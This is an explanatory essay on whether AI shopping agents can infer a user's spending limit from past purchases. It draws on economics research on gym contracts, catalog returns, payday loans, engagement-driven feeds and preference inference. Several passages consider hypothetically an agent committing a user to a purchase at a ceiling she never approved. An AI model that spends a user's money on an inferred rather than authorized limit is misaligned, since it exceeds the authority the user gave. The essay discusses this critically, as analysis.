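# Revealed versus endorsed preferences for AI agents acting on a user's behalf

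## What it means to commit a user to an inferred limit

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that can act for a user, for example by finding a product, negotiating with the seller and paying. It needs limits, above all the highest price it may accept. The user can approve such a limit, or the agent can infer one from what the user has done before. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how much people's choices reveal about what they want. The question now has practical consequences because an agent can complete a purchase based on its estimate of what the user wants.

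Ana, an invented buyer, has bought several identical pairs of headphones over a few years. She paid $90 for one pair and $120 for another, both late at night in sales with a countdown clock on the page. At other times she has never paid more than $70, and when she saw pairs at $90 and at $120 in the afternoon, she closed the page. If a friend asked her over breakfast for the most she would pay, she would think about it and answer $80.

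An agent is now shopping for Ana, and a seller asks $110. If the agent has inferred a ceiling of $120 from her highest past payment, it accepts, and Ana owes $110. If it uses the ceiling she would give at breakfast, it declines or makes a lower offer.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. Ana's midnight purchase reveals a preference for the headphones over the $120. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, an interview or a survey. An endorsed preference is one the person approves of when they consider it.

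The limit a user states may not be the one she endorses. At midnight, with little time left, Ana might type "get them, up to $120, quickly", a limit she would reject the next morning. The $80 limit is hers even if nobody ever asks for it. So an agent that takes instructions has no guarantee of finding the endorsed limit either. That depends on whether she is asked at a time and in a way that lets her think.

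All these figures are estimates of what negotiators call a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept. For a buyer, that is the highest price. The $120 is an inferred limit, which the agent derives from behavior, and the $80 is Ana's endorsed limit. The gap between them affects the negotiation before any deal closes. If the seller asks for $110, an agent using the $120 limit has $10 to spare, while an agent using the $80 limit has to talk the seller down by $30 or leave.

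The countdown clock is an example of a frame, a feature of the choice setting that changes the choice but not the options. The clock changes what Ana does without changing the headphones or their price.

### Samuelson's proposal and the condition it needs

Economists began inferring preferences from choices in an attempt to make their field more scientific. In the 1870s, the founders of modern consumer theory explained purchases by utility, which they understood as felt pleasure. The economist D. Wade Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that their successors in the 1930s and 1940s dropped the feelings and kept only a ranking of better and worse, partly because nobody could observe pleasure. In a 1938 article in the journal *Economica*, Paul Samuelson argued that this change did not go far enough. If introspection cannot tell an economist how utility behaves, he argued, many will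 doubt that it can reveal the rates at which a shopper would trade one good for another. He proposed replacing utility as the starting point with purchases, which economists can observe without any access to the shopper's mind.

Choices can stand in for utility only if they are consistent. Economists call the required condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. In Hands' plain version, someone who chooses *x* when *y* is available will choose *y* only when *x* is not available. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives a formal version for a person who picks exactly one option from every set. If the person picks *x* from a large set, they also pick *x* from any smaller set drawn from it that still contains *x*. Choices fit a single ranking from best to worst if and only if they pass this test. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved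 that any finite list of purchases passing a related test fits some utility function. The result is attractive to a programmer who has a user's order history, because the function can be computed from the list.

Ana fails the test. Let *x* be a pair of headphones for $120, and let *y* be no headphones and the $120 still in her account. At midnight she chose *x* when *y* was available, and in the afternoon she chose *y* when *x* was available. If she had never come across a $120 pair during the day, and so had never refused one, her history would be incomplete but consistent.

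An agent runs into the same trouble when it tries to compute her limit. Each purchase sets a minimum for her reservation value, and each refusal sets a maximum. In the afternoon she bought at $70 and refused at $90, which places the limit somewhere between those prices. Her considered answer of $80 lies in that range, but so would $73 or $88. The midnight purchase places the limit at $120 or higher, so no single number fits both the afternoon and midnight choices. An agent that settles on $120 has adopted the rule of using the highest price she ever paid, which ignores every refusal.

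An analyst can repair the inconsistency, but doing so does not give the agent a limit. The analyst could record both choices as acceptable to Ana and conclude that she is indifferent between buying and not buying at $120. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent at $90. This implies, absurdly, that she is indifferent between paying $120 and paying $90 for identical headphones.

A cleverer repair is to redescribe the options. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and takes the top one, candidate A's. An observer concludes that the person prefers candidate A, but the person ignored the contents and likes whichever file is on top. Ana may similarly be paying at midnight for something the observer has left out, the small thrill of beating the clock. If so, her choices are consistent, because headphones with the thrill and headphones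 without it are different goods. But she gets no thrill when an agent haggles with a seller on her behalf, so on this reading the agent can't infer from her midnight purchases whether to pay $110.

Alternatively, the analyst can keep the frame in the data. Rubinstein and Salant recommend that models of choice include what an observer can see beyond the options and the choice, such as the order in which a website lists its products. Ana then has a midnight limit and an afternoon limit. This describes her behavior accurately but leaves open which limit the agent should apply. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised a welfare test for such conflicts.

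Even consistent choices would not establish what a user actually prefers. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish "behavioral preferences", the ranking that fits a person's choices, from "mental preferences", the person's actual attitudes toward the options, and they see no reason to assume in advance that the two agree. Their extreme case is a person who, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices are perfectly consistent, but the ranking inferred from them is the reverse of their mental preferences. A similar mismatch would arise if Ana shopped for headphones only at midnight. Her history would contain no contradiction, and the agent would infer a limit of $120 with some confidence, but at breakfast she would still say $80. Returned goods and barely used gym memberships show that people do reject purchases they made freely.

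Choices do have one advantage over talk as evidence of what people want, because choosing means giving something up. Ana may say $80 because she likes to think of herself as thrifty, and she may be quite happy with the $120 pair. If she thought about how much she enjoys those headphones and raised her ceiling to $120, then $120 would be her endorsed limit under the definition of endorsement. In the example, however, she has already weighed the evidence of her purchases and still says $80.

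### Suggesting, restricting and binding

How much a wrong inference matters depends on what the agent does with it. Suggesting a product is the mildest use. An agent that infers Ana will pay $120 shows her the $110 pair, which she can buy or ignore. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, already makes suggestions this way. Amazon says it answers "What are the best deals for me?" by drawing on the customer's lists, browsing history and past purchases. *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History*, in the trade publication PYMNTS, describes the assistant as narrowing the options before they reach the cart. A bad suggestion wastes Ana's attention, and heavy narrowing may hide a pair she would have liked.

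An agent can also use an inference to restrict itself. Suppose it infers a $70 limit from Ana's afternoon purchases and asks her before pursuing anything above it. A $75 pair that she would gladly have bought may sell out while the agent waits for her answer. She would then miss a bargain, but she would not owe anyone money.

The remaining use of the inferred limit is to bind Ana, which means committing her to something she cannot freely undo, such as an accepted offer. This is easy to confuse with using the limit to restrict the agent. If $120 is a restriction, the agent must stop at that price and still needs Ana's approval to buy for less. When the agent uses $120 to bind her, it treats the figure as her approval.

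When an agent commits a user to an inferred limit, this raises the question of whether it had the authority to do so, as well as whether it guessed accurately. If the agent correctly infers that Ana's limit is $80 and accepts an offer of $78, the deal is fine by her own standard. One view is that this is enough, because the agent kept to the limit she would endorse. Another is that the agent had no business spending her money at a limit she never approved, however good the guess. A recommender system raises only the question of accuracy, because Ana makes the decision herself.

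A commitment also affects the seller, who may ship the goods or turn away other buyers after hearing "accepted". Whether the seller can then hold Ana to the price depends on the law of agency. A commitment can also distort the agent's evidence about Ana's limit. When Ana ignores a suggestion, the agent learns that its estimate was probably too high, but when it buys at $110 for her, her order history gains a purchase she never chose. An agent that learns from that history without separating its own purchases from hers will treat this one as evidence of a high limit.

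Suggestions can still do harm. If an agent shows Ana the $110 pair at midnight, next to a countdown clock, she may well approve the kind of purchase she disowns the next morning. Her approval establishes that she made the decision, but it does not guarantee that she endorses it.

### What shopping agents complete without approval in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on November 13, describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase. It is available first to US subscribers of the ChatGPT Pro plan, through personal agents that the company calls dots. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint or face scan. Steele also quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will in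 time "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within parameters they set beforehand, such as spending limits, product categories or time periods.

Google's agentic checkout, which began rolling out in November 2025, lets a shopper track an item and name the amount they want to spend. When the price falls within that amount, the shopper gets a notification and can have Google buy the item from the merchant. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* says the agent will ask permission first and buy only after the shopper has confirmed the purchase and shipping details. According to Google's help page, the agent then checks that the merchant's price matches the amount the shopper authorized.

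Google's Gemini app can attempt more. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that its task mode opened to free users on November 17, with a second set of features starting in the US. Those features let the agent phone businesses and pay with tokenized cards, which replace the card number with a substitute code. Google says the agent can still make mistakes, and in some cases it leaves the user to complete the last step of a purchase or booking.

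Amazon offers the clearest case of a purchase with no approval at the moment of sale. A customer can tell Alexa for Shopping, in Amazon's example, to "Buy these headphones when they're $75 or less". When the price drops, the assistant completes the order with the default payment method. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) contrasts this auto-buy feature with Scheduled Actions, which can fill a cart and leave the customer to review it before checkout. The trade publication Modern Retail tried auto-buy when the assistant was still called Rufus. According to its article *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the shopper still had to confirm the pricing details and tick a box marked "Auto Buy" beforehand, and then had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. A free cancellation period delays when the purchase becomes binding,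 provided the customer notices the order in time.

In each of these accounts where an agent buys without final approval, or may one day do so, the user sets the limit. None describes an agent that completes a purchase at a ceiling it inferred from past behavior. That would be a short step, however, since the Amazon assistant that reads a customer's purchase history also places orders. A limit the user sets can also differ from the one they endorse. Amazon accepts instructions such as "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". If Ana said that about a pair listed at $160, the assistant would follow her instruction exactly by buying them at $112, $32 above her ceiling.

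Mistakes of this kind may be expensive to reverse. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, says Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warn that if a customer authorizes an AI to buy and it misunderstands, the customer may have to pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, compares the agent to someone the cardholder has lent a card to, and names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. In these warnings, authorization means permission for the agent to act, which Ana could give without ever agreeing to $110.

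## Gym memberships and catalog returns: purchases that buyers later reject

The price someone paid is a good guide to what they would pay again only if the purchase turns out roughly as they expected, and often it doesn't. People join a gym and stay home, or order a winter coat on a freezing day and send it back. Economists have measured both habits in companies' sales records, the kind of data a shopping agent would learn from.

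### What gym members paid per visit

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Staff swiped a card at every visit, so the economists could match attendance to billing records. At two of the clubs, a customer could pay $12 a visit, buy a ten-visit pass for $100, or sign a monthly or annual contract with unlimited visits. The monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the member canceled. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee, paid up front, and expired after a year.

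At $80 a month, a gym contract is cheaper than a $10-per-visit pass only for people who go more than eight times a month. The 866 people who chose a monthly contract without a large employer subsidy went an average of 4.4 times a month over their first six months and paid about $75 a month, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined early in the study, the average monthly-contract member spent $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

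Members also kept paying after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, although a written note was enough to cancel. Monthly members paid extra for the option to cancel at any time, yet after a year they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled.

Overconfidence would explain the pattern. The economists interviewed 48 people at a California mall, and those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the coming month. At that rate, an $80 contract costs $8.42 a visit and is the right choice. Actual attendance at the New England clubs averaged 4.17 visits a month, though these were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. When asked to imagine going about five times a month, 30 of the 48 interviewees preferred the passes.

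Two of the more innocent explanations seem weak. The first is that members didn't know about the cheaper option, but one health insurer told its customers that they could have either 20 percent off a flat contract or a $6 fee per visit, and the 1,566 who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. The second is that members disliked the bother of passes. A pass required one short form, so they would have had to value those few minutes at more than $70. Pressure from sales staff is harder to rule out, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that it could explain most of their findings, though not the forecasts at the mall.

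### Present bias

Economists often model the gap between planning to exercise and exercising as present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens now. In the standard formula, a person choosing today values a stream of good and bad experiences *u* as

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and gives each period a little less weight than the one before. When the factor β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion.

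Suppose a Monday workout takes 10 units of effort and brings 13 units of better health later. Let β be 0.7 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. On Sunday both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the workout is worth 0.7 × (13 − 10) = 2.1, and the member plans to go. On Monday the effort counts in full and the workout is worth (0.7 × 13) − 10 = −0.9, so she stays home, although she has learned nothing new about the gym.

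Someone who knows she may skip the Monday workout she planned on Sunday might still choose the flat contract, because it makes the visit free on the day, whereas paying $10 at the door would make the workout even less attractive. Economists call such a person sophisticated, and they call someone naive if she expects to carry out Sunday's plan. Both might end up paying $17 a visit, but only the naive member would be surprised by it.

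DellaVigna and Malmendier used delays in canceling to distinguish naive gym members from sophisticated ones. If canceling takes $10 worth of bother and saves $2.33 a day, the daily cost of a $70 monthly contract, a member who weights the future by a β of 0.7 values the cost of canceling tomorrow at 0.7 × ($10 + $2.33) = $8.63, less than the $10 cost of canceling today. A naive member puts it off, sure that she will do it tomorrow, and the next day she reasons the same way. A sophisticated member foresees that she would keep putting it off, and in the economists' calculations she delays by less than 15 days on average, even if her β is as low as 0.5. A naive member with a β of 0.7 delays by about 60 days, close to what real members did. The same delays would appear if people simply overestimated how efficiently they would deal with chores, so the data don't prove that self-control is the cause.

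An agent that saw only the member's card statement would find a charge of about $80 every month and might count each one as a new decision to pay, when she actually decided once and then did nothing. If the agent also assumed that she had correctly predicted how often she would go, it would conclude that she goes to the gym at least twice a week, an error that DellaVigna and Malmendier warn economists against. An agent that also had her attendance record could divide the fee by the visits, infer that she will pay $17 for a workout, and accept $16 for a day pass somewhere else. But she had agreed to only about $8 a visit, for visits that she mostly didn't make.

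The record also doesn't show what she would reject. She may wish she had never signed the contract, or she may stand by it and wish she had gone more often. In the second case, an agent that canceled the contract would be following her choices to skip the gym rather than her plans to go. A sophisticated member could even endorse the expensive contract because it gets her to the gym four times a month instead of twice.

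### Projection bias and the winter coat

The winter coat involves a different mistake. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) argue that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. They know that a coat matters less on a mild day, but they underestimate how much less. Lecture notes by the economist Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, give the model in its simplest form:

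predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value in today's conditions

If α is 0, the prediction is accurate. If α is 1, the person expects to feel forever as they do today.

Suppose a coat will give its owner 100 days of wear, worth $1 a day on average, and today is cold enough to make wearing it worth $1.40. An accurate buyer values the coat at $100.40, which is $1.40 for today plus $99 for the other days. A buyer with an α of 0.5 expects each of the other days to be worth $1.20, so she values it at $120.20. If she pays $115, an agent reading the order will infer that coats are worth at least $115 to her, although this one will give her about $100 of use.

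Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested for this mistake using data on returns for about two million catalog orders of cold-weather items. A buyer with projection bias overvalues a coat on a cold day and is more likely to return it once it arrives. A buyer who forecasts well has no reason to return more of the coats ordered on cold days, and might return fewer, since a cold day is often followed by others. The economists estimated that when the temperature on the order date is 30°F lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent. They also used a structural model to estimate α, which came out at around one half.

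The effect is small for any single order. If buyers return 20 of every 100 coats ordered in mild weather, a 3.95 percent increase raises that number to 20.8. Cold weather may also attract less committed customers who would not have opened the catalog on a mild day and who return more of what they order. That would produce the same correlation even if nobody misjudged their own tastes.

In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather on the day of purchase also influences what people buy. Buyers were quicker to trade in a car they had bought in unusually good weather. Cars are expensive, so the bias isn't confined to purchases that people make carelessly.

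Hunger has a similar effect. Bushong describes an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among those who could expect to be hungry at delivery, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when asked, compared with 56 percent if they had recently eaten. Their hunger when asked did not affect how hungry they would be a week later.

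The worst consequence for an agent arises because buyers have many chances to buy. Bushong points out that if a coat costs more than it is worth to someone, one sufficiently cold day is enough for her to buy it, and the days when she sensibly passed it over leave no order. A purchase history therefore overrepresents the days when things looked most appealing. An agent that treats the highest past payment as the most the user is willing to pay is relying on the most distorted of those days.

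### How common regret is, and when people feel it

Retail Brew's *Consumers are still making impulse purchases and then regretting them* (2026) reports that 62 percent of more than 1,000 consumers surveyed by the marketing firm PartnerCentric had regretted at least one impulse purchase. The share of purchases that people regret could be far lower, and an agent would need that figure to judge a particular order. In *Buy Now, Think Later*, Akin and Akin (2026) surveyed 617 people in the UK to see how present bias, emotional reactivity and exposure to digital advertising relate to impulse spending. Such a survey can help identify who tends to buy on impulse, but not which of their purchases were mistakes.

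People's answers about regret also depend on when they are asked. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, studied unhealthy food and similar indulgences. Immediately after indulging, people felt less regret than they had expected and less than they felt later. The differences were larger among people who cared more about self-control. If shopping follows the same pattern, an agent that asks users whether they are happy a minute after checkout will underestimate their later regret, particularly among those most likely to change their minds.

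### Payday borrowers who saw it coming

The gym study doesn't show that people are generally bad at predicting their own behavior. Payday loans look like another case of poor prediction. They are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, typically with a charge of $15 per $100 for two weeks. Most borrowers soon take out another, and critics say they don't expect to. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in 41 stores of a large lender in Indiana in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*.

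Researchers asked payday loan customers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked the answers against a state database covering all payday lenders. The 1,205 borrowers with usable answers put the chance at 70 percent on average. In the group that received no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent borrowed again. The researchers also surveyed 103 economists, regulators and other experts, who predicted on average that borrowers would say 40 percent.

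Experience seems to explain the borrowers' accuracy. Those with three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while those with more loans were right on average. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people learn quickly from payday borrowing because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear. A skipped workout has small consequences and is easy to forget. But experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the experienced borrowers may have differed from the less experienced ones in other ways.

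The borrowers forecast their borrowing accurately, but they wanted to borrow less. The researchers offered a $100 reward to people who avoided payday loans for the next eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. The borrowers expected the reward to cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. For someone content with her future choices, the offer is like receiving $100 and then facing an extra $100 charge for borrowing. At 60 percent, the average of the two chances, that charge has an expected cost of $60, so the offer is worth $40 to her, or less if she dislikes risk. The borrowers valued it at $52, even though their answers to a question about a coin flip showed that they disliked risk. They therefore valued the pressure to borrow less at $12 or more.

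More than half of the borrowers said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 percent wanted none. The researchers used the model to estimate an average β between 0.74 and 0.83, and found that borrowers were almost fully aware of their present bias. An agent that saw a borrower take ten payday loans in a row could reasonably infer that she knew the price and expected to pay it, but not that she endorses the tenth loan.

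It would also be wrong to refuse her the loan on that basis, because someone can want to borrow less and still want to make the decision herself. Most borrowers wanted more motivation to borrow less, but they were more likely to think a legal limit on repeat borrowing would hurt them than help them, perhaps because they wanted to be able to borrow in an emergency. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing help under some assumptions.

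### Regret after a good decision

People may sincerely regret a decision because of later bad luck rather than how they made it. If two people take the same loan with the same sensible plan, and only one has a car break down, only she will regret the loan. Allcott and colleagues allow for this by including random shocks to the cost of repaying, such as a car repair or a cut in working hours.

Suppose 1,000 people each pay $80 for a nonrefundable concert ticket. Going is worth $150 to each of them, but each has a 10 percent chance of falling ill and missing it. The ticket is therefore worth $135 on average, so buying it is a good decision for all of them. About 100 will fall ill and lose their $80, and they may complain about the purchase. An agent that treats those complaints as evidence against an $80 spending limit will be wrong in every case. It will also learn nothing from an impulsive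 buyer who enjoyed the concert, because that buyer won't complain.

Regret can also come from hindsight. A shopper who pays $100 for a lamp and sees it for $70 the next day may be annoyed, and may even return it, without having changed her mind about what it is worth. Her regret bears on her endorsed limit only if she would not pay $100 again with the information she had then.

### Which traces an agent can use

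A return is one of the better signs that a buyer has rejected a purchase, because sending something back takes effort. It is most informative when the item arrived as described, still works, and the customer doesn't buy it again. Otherwise, she may have ordered two sizes to try on or found a lower price. Even a real change of mind rarely has a single visible cause. If the catalog estimate applies, when one day is 30 degrees colder than another, only about one in 26 returns of coats ordered on the colder day happens because of the temperature difference.

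Keeping an item is much weaker evidence of approval than returning it is of rejection. The same bias that delays a gym cancellation can delay a return until the deadline has passed. Return rates may also depend on the shop's rules. According to the science news site ZME Science, a University of Texas at Dallas team analyzed 21 studies and found that more lenient deadlines were associated with fewer returns. An agent comparing purchases from two shops could mistake a difference in return policy for a difference in how much the user liked the goods.

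For subscriptions, the date of last use is more informative than the date of cancellation, which at the gyms came more than two months later. An agent with access to both could stop counting renewals as approval once the visits end. But people may still want a service they don't use, such as roadside assistance, which they hope never to need. The best check is to compare actual use with the user's own forecast. If she says when she signs up that she expects to go nine times a month and she goes four, the agent knows that the purchase was based on a mistaken prediction, whether or not she regrets it.

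Time of day is weaker evidence than a return or an unused membership. In the snack experiment, it mattered because people were hungrier in the late afternoon than after lunch. A nurse on night shifts may do her most careful shopping at one in the morning. The hour becomes informative when the agent compares the same person's choices at different times, as with Ana's midnight and afternoon choices. The agent should make the same comparison for weather and hunger, but it can look up the temperature, while it usually has to guess whether the user has eaten.

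People are less likely to make a costly misprediction about a purchase they have made many times, as the experienced borrowers were, so an agent should be more suspicious of a user's first purchase of some kind than of her tenth. But repetition doesn't prove that she endorses the purchase, because she may predict a habit perfectly and still want to break it more than any other.

These signs can give an agent reason to ignore a purchase when it estimates a limit, or to ask about the purchase later, when the excitement has worn off. But the agent can't work out the limit from them, because Ana's history fits a range of limits even without the midnight orders.

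## The refilled bowl of chips: why more behavioral data does not settle what a user wants

A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that he likes chips and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that one too, and goes home wishing he had eaten less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this story to explain why people regret the time they spend on apps that seem to know their tastes so well. Watching for longer wouldn't have helped the well-meaning host, because every empty bowl looked like more evidence that the guest wanted chips. A longer order history may mislead an agent in the same way.

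### The two-system model

In the model, a user views the videos or posts in a feed one at a time, and two decision systems share control of her. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. Each item appeals to it with probability *p*, and when one does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she continues.

System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested. With every item it also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1.

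A session therefore consists of items the user wants, 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) items that she doesn't. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the net value would be negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and measure engagement by session length.

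Suppose a video is worth 3 units to an interested user and the time it takes is worth 1. The platform starts with *p* and *q* both at 0.5 and then tries out different videos.

| Videos | *p* | *q* | Wanted | Unwanted | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
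| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Making the videos more interesting lengthens the average session from three videos to five, and so does making them more moreish. The first change more than doubles the net value, while the second cuts it by two thirds. Session lengths have the same distribution after either change, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't affect it, so the platform couldn't tell which change it had made even with data from a million more sessions.

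If the platform keeps raising *p* because sessions keep getting longer, sessions are longest at 0.8, where the user watches six videos and gains nothing. Above that, she quits, although she had just been watching more than ever. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the most engaging content always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

Real content differs in several ways at once, and moreish videos may also be more enjoyable, so the best value of *p* isn't always the lowest. The most engaging content can fall short of the best content for only two reasons: it may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value,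 maximizing engagement gives the user nearly the best outcome available. They note, for example, that the most-watched calculus tutorial may well be the best one.

### What the model assumes

The model counts system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. It assumes that she correctly forecasts what a visit will be worth, unlike the overconfident gym members, and that her tastes don't change as she watches. It also assumes that the platform sees only session length, but other behavior can help show what she wants. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, for instance, the content is probably moreish. So the model shows only that a lot of one kind of behavior may not reveal what a user wants, not that behavior never can.

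The platform in the model is meant to maximize net value, not to exploit anyone, but it fails because it treats engagement as net value. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin that re-ranked the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it had only her activity to go on. A shopping agent that worked purely for Ana would have it too.

Real platforms profit from attention. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), comments from young American social media users suggest that platforms keep using engagement metrics because they suit the business. That may well be true, but a platform that stopped pursuing revenue would still have to work out what its users wanted.

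### Evidence from Netflix and Facebook

In the model, autoplay raises *p* because the next episode starts before system 2 can decide whether to watch it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American Netflix users, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. The model predicts this drop, but the experiment didn't establish that those 21 minutes were unwanted. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having.

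Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested what happens when an algorithm learns from hasty choices. They asked people to pick movies recommended by strangers, whose names suggested whether they belonged to the participant's social group. People favored recommendations from their own group, and did so more when the researchers rushed them. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

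The same researchers then audited Facebook, asking users how much they wanted to see particular posts. The News Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' answers justified. The friend-suggestion algorithm, which relies on more deliberate decisions, showed no detectable bias. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the laboratory result is clearer evidence that haste matters.

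Asking people what they want doesn't always improve their feed, either. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports Twitter findings that contrast with the Facebook audit, and warns that ranking by stated preferences could show people more of what they already agree with.

### The same record fits different preferences

Suppose an agent had watched Ana for so long that it could predict what she would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it still couldn't deduce what she wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The agent observes only the actions. For any pattern of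 actions and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into those actions, because a planner could produce the same actions whatever the person wanted.

Ana paid $90 and $120 under the midnight countdown clock but refused both prices in the afternoon. One explanation is that the headphones are worth $80 to her and the midnight clock makes her overvalue them by $40. Another is that they are worth $120 to her, and an exaggerated fear of wasting money makes her undervalue them by $40 during the day. Both explanations fit every purchase and refusal, as well as her answer of $80 at breakfast. They also predict the same future behavior, so an agent could predict her perfectly and still not know which is true. An agent offered the headphones for $110 should decline if the first explanation is true and accept if the second is.

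Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the data. It doesn't help with Ana, since each explanation consists of a value, a $40 error and a time of day. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in general the rule can even favor a wrong explanation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. Adding "and she wants to do exactly what she does" takes only a few more lines, so the explanation that Ana has never made a mistake is about as simple as an explanation can get.

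An equally short program describes a user who wants nothing but acts the same way. It is also easy to reverse any explanation by negating both the wants and the planner, which gives a person who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always chooses badly.

A friend's explanation of Ana's behavior, based on stable wants and particular weaknesses, is probably longer because it must specify how strong each weakness is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this kind of explanation is longer but do not prove it, and their proofs about the short explanations assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

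### What breaks the tie

People often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Most of Ana's friends would assume that she thinks more clearly at breakfast than under a countdown clock. An agent that shared this assumption could settle on $80, but a programmer would have to supply the assumption because it isn't in her order history.

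A poor assumption about how people choose can make the problem worse. Programs that infer goals from behavior often assume that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. Such a program might treat one midnight purchase as an accident, but ten would push its estimate toward $120. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behavior will ever be completely free of mistaken assumptions.

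Surveys can help. In the video example, the two changes that produced five-video sessions look identical in the viewing data. But among users who watch ten videos, those with the more interesting videos gain about 14.5 units on average, while those with the more moreish videos lose about 1.5. The platform could detect this difference by asking a small sample of users how satisfied they were. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) suggest extending such answers to similar people. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos and teenage athletes don't, a grocery algorithm could treat the two groups differently. A spending limit is more personal, and a rule that works for most people Ana's age may be wrong for her.

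But survey answers are also behavior, and Ana might say $80 only because she is too cautious at breakfast. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, deal with this by explicitly assuming that people give more weight to a film's lasting value, and less to its immediate appeal, when they rate it than when they choose it. This lets them use ratings and choices to estimate value and temptation separately. In tests on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation. The assumption is plausible, though the ratings and choices alone couldn't prove it.

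If Ana approves an $80 limit for a particular purchase, the agent can follow that instruction without working out whether she is careless at midnight or too cautious at breakfast. If she gave the approval under a countdown clock, the agent would again have to work out whether her choice reflected what she wants.

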